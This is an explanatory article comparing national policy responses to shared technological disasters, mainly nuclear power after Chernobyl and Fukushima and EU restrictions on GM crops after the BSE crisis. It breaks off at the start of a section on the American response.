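# Divergent national responses to the same technological disaster

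## How to compare national responses to one disaster

Governments often treat a technology in opposite ways after the same disaster. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Germany closed several of its reactors within months and shut the last one in April 2023. China temporarily stopped approving new reactors, then went on building them. The accident happened outside both countries, and both governments had access to the same reports about it.

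World totals hide differences between national responses. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, counted 13 reactor closures worldwide in 2011, most of them in Germany. They also found that world nuclear output nearly doubled between 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, and 2010. In their view, a nuclear disaster's consequences appear in the decisions of individual countries and hardly at all in world totals.

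Political scientists and sociologists study such cases to find out what, apart from the disaster itself, determines a country's response. The same question comes up with genetically modified crops, offshore oil drilling, pandemics, aircraft, vaccines and, since 2023, artificial intelligence.

### Shared shocks, focusing events and policy windows

A shared shock is a single event or wave of events that many governments learn of at about the same time and must respond to. Leaving the rules unchanged also counts as a response, because by then the press and parliament have asked the government what it plans to do.

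The better-known idea of a focusing event is narrower. It refers to a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws public and political attention to a problem. The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 and used it loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland's stricter 1997 definition, as reproduced in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), requires an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to future harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will draw.

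Researchers disagree about whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues say it was not, because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts, and it was not confined to one area. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats it as a prime example. The label matters little for comparing countries, because the pandemic was a shared shock that governments had to answer at roughly the same time.

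Attention matters because it can open a policy window, a short period after an event when a large policy change is easier to pass. This idea also comes from Kingdon, whose model has three parallel streams: problems competing for attention, solutions that officials and advocates have worked out, and politics, meaning the public mood, the interest groups and the parties in power. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes a window as a brief chance to join the three streams, and somebody has to do that work.

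The solution usually has to exist before the disaster. Attention tends to shift to another problem before anyone can design a remedy, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows for policy change close unused. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) gives the USA Patriot Act as an example of a ready-made solution. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004. Birkland also describes how, after a disaster, advocates of change hurry while their opponents try to slow things down until the drawbacks of acting have become visible.

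Advocates also need the consent of veto players, which *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines as the individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. A single-party government in a Westminster system is the only veto player. Coalitions, presidential systems and federations have several, and the potential for change shrinks as their number grows or their positions move apart. Because veto players can block changes to whatever law is in force, they should be able to stop a government alarmed by the disaster from shutting down an industry, and to stop a later government from reversing a phase-out already in law. They should matter less where a minister or regulator can suspend a licence alone.

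### A scale of responses

"Restricting" a technology can mean anything from a tougher inspection to abolition. Six responses cover most of what governments do.

| Response | What the government does | Existing use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Keeps its rules and plans | Continues |
| Review | Orders an inquiry or inspection before deciding on any new rule | Continues |
| Safety tightening | Imposes stricter rules or inspections | Continues under the new rules |
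| Suspension | Orders an immediate and temporary stop to use or sale | Stops for now |
| Moratorium | Pauses new permits, construction or operations for a set or open period | Depends on what the pause covers |
| Phase-out | Makes a binding decision to end use by a date | Continues until that date |

The order follows how far a government commits itself, which can differ a good deal from how much nuclear power it switches off. According to figures that Hoffman and Durlak compiled from the International Atomic Energy Agency, nuclear power's share of electricity fell from 29.3 per cent in 2010 to 1.7 per cent in 2013 in Japan, and from 22.6 to 15.5 per cent in Germany. But Germany was the one with a binding exit, and Japan began restarting reactors in 2015, so output in 2013 was a misleading guide to which country was giving up nuclear power.

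A country can also climb several steps in a few months. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered safety checks within weeks of Fukushima, set up a task force, and later required plants to add protection and instruments. A comparison has to record both the review and the safety tightening that followed, with dates. It also has to examine what a new rule contains. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a law passed after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

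### Three measurements

A fair comparison needs each country's policy path before the disaster, its response within about a year, and its position a decade later.

The path includes both a country's starting point and the direction in which it was already moving. It covers the laws in force, the plants or products on order, trends in the technology's use, and any prior conflict, meaning organised opposition to the technology and worked-out alternatives to it before the disaster.

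A year gives a government time to move beyond its first statements, while the disaster is still the most likely reason for what it does. The one-year cut-off is a convention. Birkland looked for effects on the political agenda over two years, and accepts that some effects fade much sooner and others take far longer to unfold.

A comparison made ten years after the disaster can account for suspensions that lapsed and phase-outs that a later government reversed. DeLeo and colleagues, following earlier work, note that policy dynamics often take a decade or more to show. But over that time other causes also affect policy, and their effects can be mistaken for the disaster's. In July 2015, for example, France's National Assembly voted to cut the nuclear share of the country's electricity from 75 to 50 per cent by 2025. Hoffman and Durlak found that the bill's supporters presented it as a way to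 diversify supply, and that worries about an accident like Fukushima did not seem to drive it.

A hypothetical example shows what goes wrong without the first measurement. Norvia and Sudland each have 20 plants when a plant of the same type explodes in a third country. Norvia has been closing one plant a year for a decade, while Sudland has been opening one a year. After the explosion, Norvia's parliament passes a phase-out law that closes the remaining plants at one a year. Sudland freezes new permits for several years, then slowly resumes building.

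| | Norvia | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| Plants ten years before the disaster | 30 | 10 |
| Plants in the year of the disaster | 20 | 20 |
| Plants ten years after, had the old path continued | 10 | 30 |
| Plants ten years after, in fact | 10 | 22 |
| Change since the disaster | −10 | +2 |
| Difference from the old path | 0 | −8 |

The disaster had a larger estimated effect on the number of plants in Sudland than in Norvia, even though Norvia has a phase-out law and half as many plants as before. The estimate is the actual change minus the change expected on the country's earlier path. Norvia lost 10 plants but was already on course to lose 10, so the estimated effect is zero. Sudland gained two but was on course to gain 10, so the estimated effect is −8.

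Even so, a zero in Norvia's column does not prove that the disaster had no effect there. The closures might have stalled without it, and the new law may make them harder to reverse. A straight-line projection is only a guess at what would have happened without the disaster, which nobody can observe.

A disaster can be blamed for a policy change that came before it. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones concluded that the civilian nuclear option in the United States was in practice dead by 1974, five years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Birkland cites their work to counter many Americans' belief that the accident ended the building of nuclear plants in the country. By 1974, the small circle of officials and members of Congress that had promoted nuclear power had lost control of the subject. Baumgartner and Jones call that kind of control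 a "policy monopoly". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains the term as a stable arrangement that governs both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it.

Germany's response is harder to classify because it depends on the baseline. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a plan in 2002 to end nuclear generation by 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' licences by 12 years on average, and after Fukushima it went back to an early exit. This was a large change from the 2010 policy, but it returned the country roughly to the 2002 plan. Output figures can't determine which baseline to use, because the nuclear share fell from 30.6 per cent in 2000 to 22.6 per cent in 2010, and a trend line through those figures would not reflect the extension. It therefore makes sense to report the change against both baselines.

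### What a shared shock can show, and where the method is weak

Suppose one country bans a chemical after a factory fire and another keeps it after a small leak. The difference may come from the countries or from the accidents. If both countries are responding to the same fire, then to a first approximation the accident cannot explain the difference. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) attributes the varying aftermath of disasters to the nature of the event and to the make-up of the policy community, meaning the groups and officials who deal with the subject. Comparing national responses to one disaster holds the event constant while the policy community varies.

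Gourevitch (1977), in *International Trade, Domestic Coalitions, and Liberty*, compared societies under a common shock to "test-tube solutions that respond differently to the same reagent". The shock he studied was the long fall in world prices from 1873 to 1896. Germany and France responded with high tariffs on both farm and factory goods, the United States protected only industry, and Britain kept both kinds of tariff low. Gourevitch sorted the possible reasons into economic interests, political institutions, a country's place among other states, and ideas about the economy. All four seemed to fit Germany, a common problem when studying a single case. He found that the economic groups' interests could have supported a low-tariff coalition as easily as the high-tariff one that won. Interests alone therefore could not explain the result, and he turned to the voting rules and offices that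 favoured the great landowners. Comparison with other countries then tests whether an explanation holds outside Germany.

In *Transboundary crises as critical junctures*, Kuipers, Bezes and Fleischer set out to compare how the Netherlands, France and Germany reorganised government after Chernobyl and after the attacks of 2001. Adding a second shock to the design helps to separate a country's general habits in a crisis from its attitude to one technology.

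The most obvious weakness is the small number of countries. Only about thirty run nuclear power stations, and they differ in many more ways than that. Hoffman and Durlak studied the United States, France and Germany, and chose them partly because their responses diverged. They attribute Germany's exit to a renewable-energy industry ready to fill the gap, an anti-nuclear movement that appealed to old ties between Germany and Japan, and a national committee that made the ethical case against nuclear power. This account is plausible, but it rests on one country that left and two that stayed. Because all these conditions were present in Germany together, the comparison cannot show which were necessary. Adding countries would not fully solve the problem. Tsebelis points out that a larger sample does not remove the bias if the cases that exist differ from those that might have existed. For instance,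 a count of countries that closed reactors after Fukushima leaves out those that rejected nuclear power decades ago.

Countries also differ in their exposure to the same shock. Gourevitch called the economic stimuli of 1873 uniform, yet the cheap grain that ruined European farmers brought an export boom to the American and Argentine plains where it was grown. After a nuclear accident, fallout reaches some countries and misses others, and only some run the same type of reactor as the one that failed. Giving up nuclear power is also harder for some countries than for others. In 2010 France got 74.1 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, more than three times the German share.

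How far removed a country is from a disaster is partly a matter of argument. In Hoffman and Durlak's analysis, American and French safety documents described Fukushima as the result of extreme natural forces that were unlikely to strike at home. The day after the earthquake, the leaders of the German Greens said that if such an accident could happen in a high-tech country like Japan, nuclear power was uncontrollable. A comparison of national responses therefore holds the physical event constant, but not its meaning, which varies as soon as politicians begin to interpret it.

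Governments also watch one another. Gourevitch acknowledged that policymakers may copy successful countries, and DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which the experience of nearby jurisdictions influenced policy during the brief window after a disaster. If one regulator suspends a product on Monday and eleven others follow by Friday, the suspensions may reflect twelve independent judgements or only one. Exact dates and the reasons each regulator gave at the time help to distinguish these cases. A regulator that cites its own data adds evidence about what makes countries act, while one that cites its neighbour's decision mostly adds evidence about imitation.

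## Nuclear power after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether reactor 4 could power its own cooling system after a power cut until the diesel generators started. They did not follow safety procedures, the reactor's design made it unstable, and a sudden power surge blew it apart. Graphite in the core caught fire, and radioactive material escaped for ten days. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* counts 31 deaths from the accident itself. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated that radiation could eventually cause up to several thousand fatal cancers, in populations where perhaps a hundred thousand people would die of cancer from other causes.

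Shifting winds carried the fallout over most of Europe, but it came down mainly where rain fell as the cloud passed. Outside the Soviet Union, people in the worst-affected parts of Europe received 1 or 2 millisieverts, about as much as people get from natural sources in a year. Elsewhere the dose was often a small fraction of that.

Official advice on food varied even more than the fallout did. *Response to an accident in theory and in practice* (Salo and Daglish, 1988) points out that there were no internationally agreed "derived intervention levels", the amounts of contamination at which authorities should act. West Germany's federal advisers recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse chose 20. Italy temporarily banned the sale of leafy vegetables, and France restricted nothing. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, some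 governments only increased their monitoring. The agency blames the differences partly on misread guidelines and political pressure, and reports that confusion was worst near borders, where people could compare the advice of two governments.

Decisions about reactors were slower, and they diverged as well.

| Country | Before the accident | By the end of 1987 | About ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|
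| Italy | Three working reactors, two under construction | Referendums, then a pause on new plants | No nuclear power |
| France | 43 reactors, more under construction | No change of policy | More than 55 reactors |
| Sweden | 12 reactors, all due to close by 2010 | Government plans two early closures | 12 reactors, early closures dropped |
| West Germany | No construction begun since 1982 | New environment ministry, no phase-out | Most western reactors still running |
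| Switzerland | Five reactors | No change of policy | Five reactors, moratorium on new ones |
| Soviet Union | Large building programme | Reactors of the Chernobyl type refitted | Ukraine and Armenia return to nuclear power |

### Italy and France

Italians voted on 8 and 9 November 1987, eighteen months after the accident. Italy's constitution lets 500,000 voters demand a referendum, but only to repeal all or part of an existing law. The organisers therefore could not ask whether the country should have nuclear power. Instead they chose three legal provisions that supported the nuclear programme, and asked voters to strike them out:

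- the power of a committee of ministers to choose the site of a power station when local authorities had failed to do so in time (about 81 per cent voted for repeal);
- payments to municipalities and regions that accepted nuclear or coal-fired stations (about 80 per cent);
- permission for ENEL, the state electricity company, to take part in building and running nuclear plants abroad (about 72 per cent).

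None of these repeals closed a reactor, and ENEL could legally have kept running its plants. *Same events, different trajectories*, a comparison of four European countries by Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, describes the vote as a decisive rejection of nuclear energy, which it was politically. The government treated the result as a verdict on the whole technology. It announced a five-year pause on new plants and halted work on the two reactors at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome. The Latina plant closed at the end of 1987. The other two, Trino and Caorso, had already stopped for refuelling and never restarted, and in 1990 ministers made their closure permanent. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but voters rejected the plan in a second referendum in June 2011.

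France, by contrast, kept building reactors. On 6 May 1986 the agriculture ministry announced that distance had completely spared French territory from the fallout. Within days officials had to publish readings that contradicted this. The episode damaged trust in the state's radiation experts for decades but had little effect on the building programme. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, finished the reactors it had under construction and began two more, at Civaux, in 1988 and 1991.

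Two new reactor projects in ten years was still a steep drop for EDF, which had begun several a year in the 1970s, but the drop came before Chernobyl. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than EDF had forecast, and by the mid-1980s France was heading for more generating capacity than it needed.

A common explanation for France's persistence with nuclear power is its lack of domestic fuel. *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development* (Mattsson, 2014), an undergraduate thesis comparing six countries, concludes that dependence on imported energy and the centralisation of government mattered most in whether an accident derailed a nuclear programme. Italy, which was not one of the six, is a useful test. It had hardly any coal or oil and imported about four-fifths of its energy, at least as large a share as France. If import dependence protected nuclear programmes, it should have protected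 Italy's.

Dependence on imported energy did matter in France, but twelve years before Chernobyl, when the government responded to the 1973 oil crisis by ordering reactors on a scale that Italy only planned. By 1986 nuclear power supplied about 70 per cent of French electricity, whereas in Italy its share never rose above 4.6 per cent, according to Dei and colleagues. Italy could replace that small share with oil, gas and imported electricity, much of which came from French reactors, but France had no substitute close to the scale it needed.

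Both countries had nationalised their electricity industries, France in 1946 and Italy in 1962, so state ownership cannot explain the difference. But the French state was much better at getting plants built. Pierre Messmer's government adopted the large nuclear programme in March 1974 without a vote in parliament, and EDF then ordered long series of near-identical reactors from a single manufacturer. In Italy, ENEL's four nuclear stations used three different types of reactor. An Italian plan of 1975 called for about twenty large units, but local opposition blocked most of the sites. In 1983 parliament tried to break the deadlock by giving ministers the power to impose a site, but voters repealed that power in the 1987 referendum.

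France had also seen conflict over nuclear power before Chernobyl. Protesters fought the police at the site of the Superphénix fast reactor in 1977, and François Mitterrand cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany after winning the presidency in 1981. His election programme had also promised a referendum on nuclear power, but he never called one, and French citizens could not force him to. Under the constitution, only the president could call a national referendum, at the proposal of the government or parliament, and energy policy was not among the permitted subjects.

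Italian opponents of nuclear power could gather signatures to call a referendum. Their petition forced every party to take a position while memories of Chernobyl were fresh, and the Socialists and Communists, who had both supported nuclear power, came out for repeal. In veto player terms, the referendum let the public bypass a governing coalition that had no plan to leave nuclear power.

Public opinion may have made French policy easier to sustain, but the evidence is less direct. The political scientist Fabio Franchino analysed eleven Eurobarometer surveys from 1978 to 2008, with more than 100,000 respondents. In most countries with nuclear power, people in the political centre changed their minds most after an accident. In France, people on the left did, so the group most likely to oppose nuclear power had unusually unstable views on it. In Italy, left and right disagreed more near a plant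 than elsewhere. However, each survey questioned different people, and opinions in 1996 or 2008 may be as much a result of national policy as a cause of it.

### Sweden, West Germany and Switzerland

Sweden had already decided to give up nuclear power when the Chernobyl cloud arrived. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, its politicians agreed to a referendum, held on 23 March 1980, with three options that would all eventually end nuclear power. The first two allowed Sweden to complete and use twelve reactors, then phase them out as jobs and welfare permitted. The second added public ownership and energy saving. The third ruled out further expansion and would have closed the six reactors in operation within ten years. The first option got 18.9 per cent, the second 39.1 and the third 38.7. Parliament then set 2010 as the final year for nuclear power.

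Chernobyl led Sweden's Social Democratic government to bring forward the start of this phase-out. Ministers proposed closing two reactors early, and in 1988 parliament set the dates at 1995 and 1996. That year it also decided that carbon dioxide emissions should not rise, and it was already protecting the country's remaining wild rivers from new dams. With unions and heavy industry also worried about electricity prices, the Social Democrats, Liberals and Centre Party agreed in 1991 to drop the two dates. Parliament abandoned the 2010 deadline in 1997. Two reactors, both at Barsebäck, closed in 1999 and 2005, but Sweden kept the other ten running after that.

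Exposure to fallout also affected Swedish votes. In *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, Mehic (2023) compared election results with the level of radioactive caesium on the ground in each municipality. After adjusting for views on nuclear power before the accident, he found that voters in high-fallout areas were more likely to choose the Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. Because the caesium fell where it rained, the comparison is close to an experiment, unlike most cross-country studies. But the Greens had only about 5.5 per cent of the national vote and were not in government when the larger parties dropped the early closures.

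In West Germany, Helmut Kohl's government created a federal ministry for the environment and reactor safety within six weeks of the explosion, because confusion over food limits had made the existing division of responsibilities look indefensible. The new ministry tightened monitoring but closed no reactors. Brokdorf, a plant near Hamburg that had drawn mass protests since the 1970s, began supplying electricity in October 1986, and three more large plants had done so by 1989. Kohl's coalition won the January 1987 election.

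The larger change was among the opposition Social Democrats, who had governed through most of the expansion of nuclear power. At their congress in Nuremberg in August 1986, they resolved to end its use within ten years. They already faced competition from the Greens, who had held seats in the Bundestag since 1983 (Dei and colleagues mistakenly date their arrival to after Chernobyl). The Greens' earlier success helps to explain why the Social Democrats moved so fast. The Social Democrats did not return to federal office until 1998.

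Anyone assessing Chernobyl's effect on German policy ten years later would have missed what may have been its most important result. In 1996 Germany had no phase-out law, and most of the western reactors that had operated in 1986 were still running. Those in the former East Germany had closed around reunification, mainly because of safety and cost. The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power within four months of the accident, but their phase-out law did not come until 2002, sixteen years after the explosion. Without Chernobyl, the Greens might still have pushed the party in the same direction, but later.

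Swiss voters, unlike Italians, could propose new constitutional provisions, so they could vote directly on whether to keep reactors. On 23 September 1990, 54.5 per cent approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants, and 52.9 per cent rejected a phase-out of existing ones. The country had been similarly divided in February 1979, before Three Mile Island, when an initiative to make new plants much harder to approve failed with 48.8 per cent in favour. Parliament had given up the long-disputed Kaiseraugst project, near Basel, before the 1990 vote, so the moratorium stopped no plant that was close to being built. In 2003 voters rejected both an extension of the moratorium and another phase-out proposal.

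Access to referendums does not by itself lead a country to abandon nuclear power. Swiss voters had more access to them than Italians but kept their reactors, which supplied about two-fifths of Switzerland's electricity. The Swiss also voted four years after the accident, when opinion had calmed in some countries. In Franchino's data, attitudes to nuclear risk had returned to their earlier level in some parts of Europe after five years, but not in others.

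### The Soviet Union and its successors

The Soviet government blamed the accident on operator error and, more reluctantly, on the reactor's design. Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which the nuclear reaction could speed up when cooling water turned to steam. The control rods, which should have stopped the reaction, could briefly increase it as they entered the core. Engineers altered the remaining RBMKs by adding neutron absorbers, changing the fuel and making the rods work faster. These safety changes allowed the reactors to stay in use. Two of Chernobyl's three undamaged units were running again before the end of 1986, and the last of the three did not close until December 2000.

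Political reform soon gave the public a say in nuclear power. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* recounts how the Ukrainian environmental group Zeleny Svit (Green World) helped organise demonstrations by tens of thousands of people in Kiev in 1989. In 1990 the group persuaded election candidates to oppose nuclear power, and parliament declared a five-year moratorium on building new plants. Lithuanian nationalists campaigned against the Ignalina plant, which had two large RBMKs, and work on a third stopped. Armenia shut its two reactors in early 1989, though a devastating earthquake the previous December was a more immediate reason than Chernobyl.

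These republics had opposed reactors built on orders from Moscow. After independence, they found that the reactors reduced their dependence on Russian oil and gas, which were becoming more expensive as Moscow sought higher prices. Ukraine lifted its moratorium in 1993, two years early, and connected a sixth reactor at Zaporizhzhia in 1995. Armenia restarted one of its reactors that same year, after several winters in which households had electricity for only a few hours a day. Lithuania ran Ignalina until 2009, when it closed the plant to meet a condition of European Union membership. Ukraine and Belarus had suffered far more from the accident than Italy had, yet Ukraine went back to building reactors within a decade. When a country lacks enough energy for the winter, the severity of the harm is a poor guide to how long a restriction will last.

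### Did Chernobyl end the growth of nuclear power?

The claim that Chernobyl ended nuclear plant construction is hard to accept without qualification, given the order of events. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes this claim about the United States, and people often make it about the whole world.

Reactor construction starts peaked in 1976, ten years before Chernobyl. Statista's *Number of nuclear reactor construction starts worldwide from 1954 to 2023* (2024) puts the peak at 42, and the Austrian climate ministry, BMK, puts it at 44. Cancellations peaked in 1978, according to Energy Transition, a website on energy policy, so the decline began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 too. Electricity demand had slowed after the oil crisis, while interest rates and building costs had risen. Hoffman and Durlak report that starts fell steeply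 from the late 1970s to no more than five a year by the mid-1990s. A small recovery in the early 1980s interrupted the decline but faded after Chernobyl.

The number of reactors in operation followed a different course because plants take years to build. BMK reports that 33 reactors began generating electricity in 1985, most of them products of the previous decade's boom. Growth was bound to slow once that backlog cleared, but the world total still rose from 363 reactors in 1985 to 442 in 1996 (the 1996 figure is from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Status in 1996*, 1997). Construction began on only three reactors in 1996. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, which excludes reactors that have stood idle for long periods, puts the all-time peak at 438 in 2002 and the total on 1 January 2026 at 404, as RenewEconomy reports.

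Chernobyl could still have prevented a recovery. *Global highlights for 2025*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts 11 construction starts in 2025, nine of them in China, and says that only 2009 and 2010 had more in the past forty years. Starts since the accident have therefore never come near their 1970s level. Chernobyl may have had a lasting effect, but high costs and slow growth in demand would explain the pattern equally well.

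The most ambitious attempt to measure the effect is by the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper. They cover the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and count how many operating reactors each gained or lost every year. Their equation is

*growth*ᵢₜ = β · *PostChernobyl*ₜ + Γ*X*ᵢₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

where *i* is a country and *t* a year. The coefficient β is the change in yearly growth after the accident, γ allows each country its own average, and *X* holds other influences such as income. The authors run it separately for the 15 countries that scored as democracies in 1985, which then had 294 of the world's 363 reactors.

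| Change in reactors gained per country per year | Country averages only | Adding GDP per head | Adding each country's own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | 0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

Growth fell by about one reactor a year in the average democracy, several times the drop in other countries. All of these estimates are statistically significant except the estimate of 0.01.

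The measured break in the trend around 1986 is weaker evidence of Chernobyl's effect than it looks. The accident happened for every country at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and β includes the effect of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s, such as the collapse in oil prices in early 1986. Grid connections also lag behind decisions to build. Reactors that joined the grid in 1987 had usually been under construction since around 1980, and fewer were on their way because construction starts had been falling since 1976. The democracies had led the boom of the 1970s, so they would have shown the sharpest slowdown even without the accident. A study of construction starts would have found much of the decline already under way before 1986.

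The accident could have affected nuclear power quickly by closing reactors, as in Italy, or by delaying those that were nearly finished. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the same research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, for example, was essentially complete in 1986 when the governor of neighbouring Massachusetts, citing Chernobyl, refused to submit evacuation plans for towns near it. It did not supply power until 1990. But Seabrook and several other American reactors did open after 1986, which is hard to reconcile with the research's claim that the number of US plants "fully stopped growing".

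Makarin and colleagues have stronger evidence from within two countries, where they can compare politicians who had ties to coal and oil with those who did not, in the same country and at the same time. In the United States, they linked campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members did not cast fewer pro-nuclear votes when they received more of these donations. Afterwards they did, and the shift was strongest on closely contested bills. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident, but no more likely to raise other questions of public safety.

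Fossil-fuel interests explain less of the differences within Europe. The earlier version of the paper found a sharper slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. But West Germany, which had a huge coal industry and a powerful mining union, kept its reactors running, while Italy, which had almost no coal, closed all of its reactors.

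## Mad cow disease and the transatlantic split over genetically modified crops

After Chernobyl, governments reconsidered nuclear power, the technology that had failed. Ten years later, the mad cow disease crisis in Britain contributed to European restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops, although these crops had played no part in it. By 1999, American farmers were growing GM varieties on more than half of US soybean land.

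### BSE and the failure of reassurance

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Misfolded proteins called prions cause it by making normal proteins misfold too. Ordinary cooking does not destroy prions. British vets identified the disease in late 1986. It had spread because processors turned slaughterhouse waste into meat and bone meal, which farmers fed to cattle, so the remains of infected animals infected others. The *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), from the official BSE Inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips, called this recycling "a recipe for disaster".

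In July 1988 the government banned cattle and sheep feed containing protein from those animals, and in 1989 it banned the most dangerous cattle offal from human food. More than 25,000 cattle born after the feed ban still developed BSE, according to a UK Parliament briefing. Ministry scientists mainly blamed feed that was already in the supply chain and mills that could still use the same protein in pig and chicken feed.

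Ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the press, as the BBC recalled when the BSE inquiry reported. The inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk to people was remote. But the government had introduced controls in case BSE could kill humans, and had not told the public about that possibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* quotes the inquiry's description of "an approach whose object was sedation".

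On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told parliament about ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. According to Hansard (1996), the parliamentary record, he said there was still no scientific proof of a link to BSE, but the government's advisers thought exposure to it before the 1989 offal ban was "the most likely explanation". He added that the risk from eating beef was now likely to be extremely small. Harriet Harman, for the opposition, replied that public confidence was "hanging by a thread" and that local authorities were already taking beef off school menus. The new disease, variant CJD, eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

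Other European countries began to ban British beef within days. On 27 March the European Commission, the EU's executive, suspended exports of British cattle, beef and many derived products to the whole world. The Commission's decision, *Emergency measures to protect against bovine spongiform encephalopathy* (1996), covered countries outside the EU so that the meat could not re-enter the EU through them.

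Britain challenged the suspension and lost in 1998. The European Court of Justice held that where a health risk is uncertain, EU institutions may act before its "reality and seriousness" become fully apparent. This is the reasoning of the precautionary principle, though the court did not name it. The principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious possible harm. The EU treaty had included it since 1993, but only in its chapter on the environment. France kept its own ban on British beef after the EU began to relax the rules, but dropped it in 2002. The EU lifted the last special export restrictions on British beef in 2006.

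### From beef to soybeans

On 3 April 1996, two weeks after Dorrell's statement, the EU approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The first harvest reached European ports that autumn, mixed with ordinary soybeans. Much processed food contains soy, and the modified kind was not labelled, so shoppers could not avoid it.

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, introduced a tomato paste made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary paste, and sold well at first. British shoppers evidently had no fixed objection to GM food when BSE became a human disease, though the low price may have helped sales.

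BSE affected the debate over GM food because officials and scientific advisers who had vouched for beef were now vouching for GM food, often with the same assurance that there was no evidence of harm, though nobody claimed that GM soybeans could cause BSE. The BSE Inquiry called confidence in government statements about risk "a further casualty" of the disease. Environmental groups could also present GM crops as another experiment by industrial agriculture on people who had not agreed to take part.

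BSE weakened the European Commission as well. In early 1997 a European Parliament inquiry accused it of playing down the disease. Under threat of dismissal, the Commission moved its scientific committees out of the agriculture department. That January it had approved a GM maize that produced its own insecticide, although France was the only one of the 15 member governments to support it. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks, and the Commission did not force them to lift the bans.

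British retailers began removing GM ingredients without being legally required to. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, dropped them from its own-brand products in 1998. That August the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. The Royal Society later judged the work flawed, but by then his claim had made headlines for months. In the first half of 1999, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé all promised to remove GM ingredients from their own products. They had little reason to resist. The new soybean made weed control easier for American farmers but offered European shoppers no noticeable benefit, and once one chain had gone GM-free, its rivals risked losing customers.

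Approvals of GM products stopped in 1998. The campaign group GMWatch, in *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), dates the last approvals of GM foods to April of that year and the last of live plants, two carnations, to October. National governments also took their own measures. Emmott, in *Towards a Meaningful Moratorium on GMOs*, quotes the French prime minister's announcement in July 1998 of a two-year moratorium on GM plants that could breed with wild relatives. He also quotes a British minister's report that the industry had promised to keep insect-resistant crops out of the country for three years.

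In June 1999 EU environment ministers refused to declare a formal moratorium on new GM approvals, as BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reported. But Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block them until the EU had a law on labelling and tracing GM products. They wanted to restore public confidence and apply the precautionary principle, according to edie's *EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations*.

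The five countries held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where the member governments decide, and 26 were enough to block a proposal. If the Council deadlocked, the Commission could still approve a product alone, as it had with the maize in 1997, but it did not do so again until 2004. The moratorium therefore depended on both the blocking minority and the Commission's reluctance to overrule governments on food safety so soon after BSE.

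Here, veto players helped restrict an industry instead of shielding it. European law prohibited each GM product until it was approved, so governments that could block approval could keep the product off the market.

The labelling and tracing rules passed in 2003. On 19 May 2004 the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta after the governments had again failed to agree, as Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends*. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to lift national bans on EU-approved products, but 22 of the 25 governments voted against doing so, according to Lab Online's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*.

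### The American response

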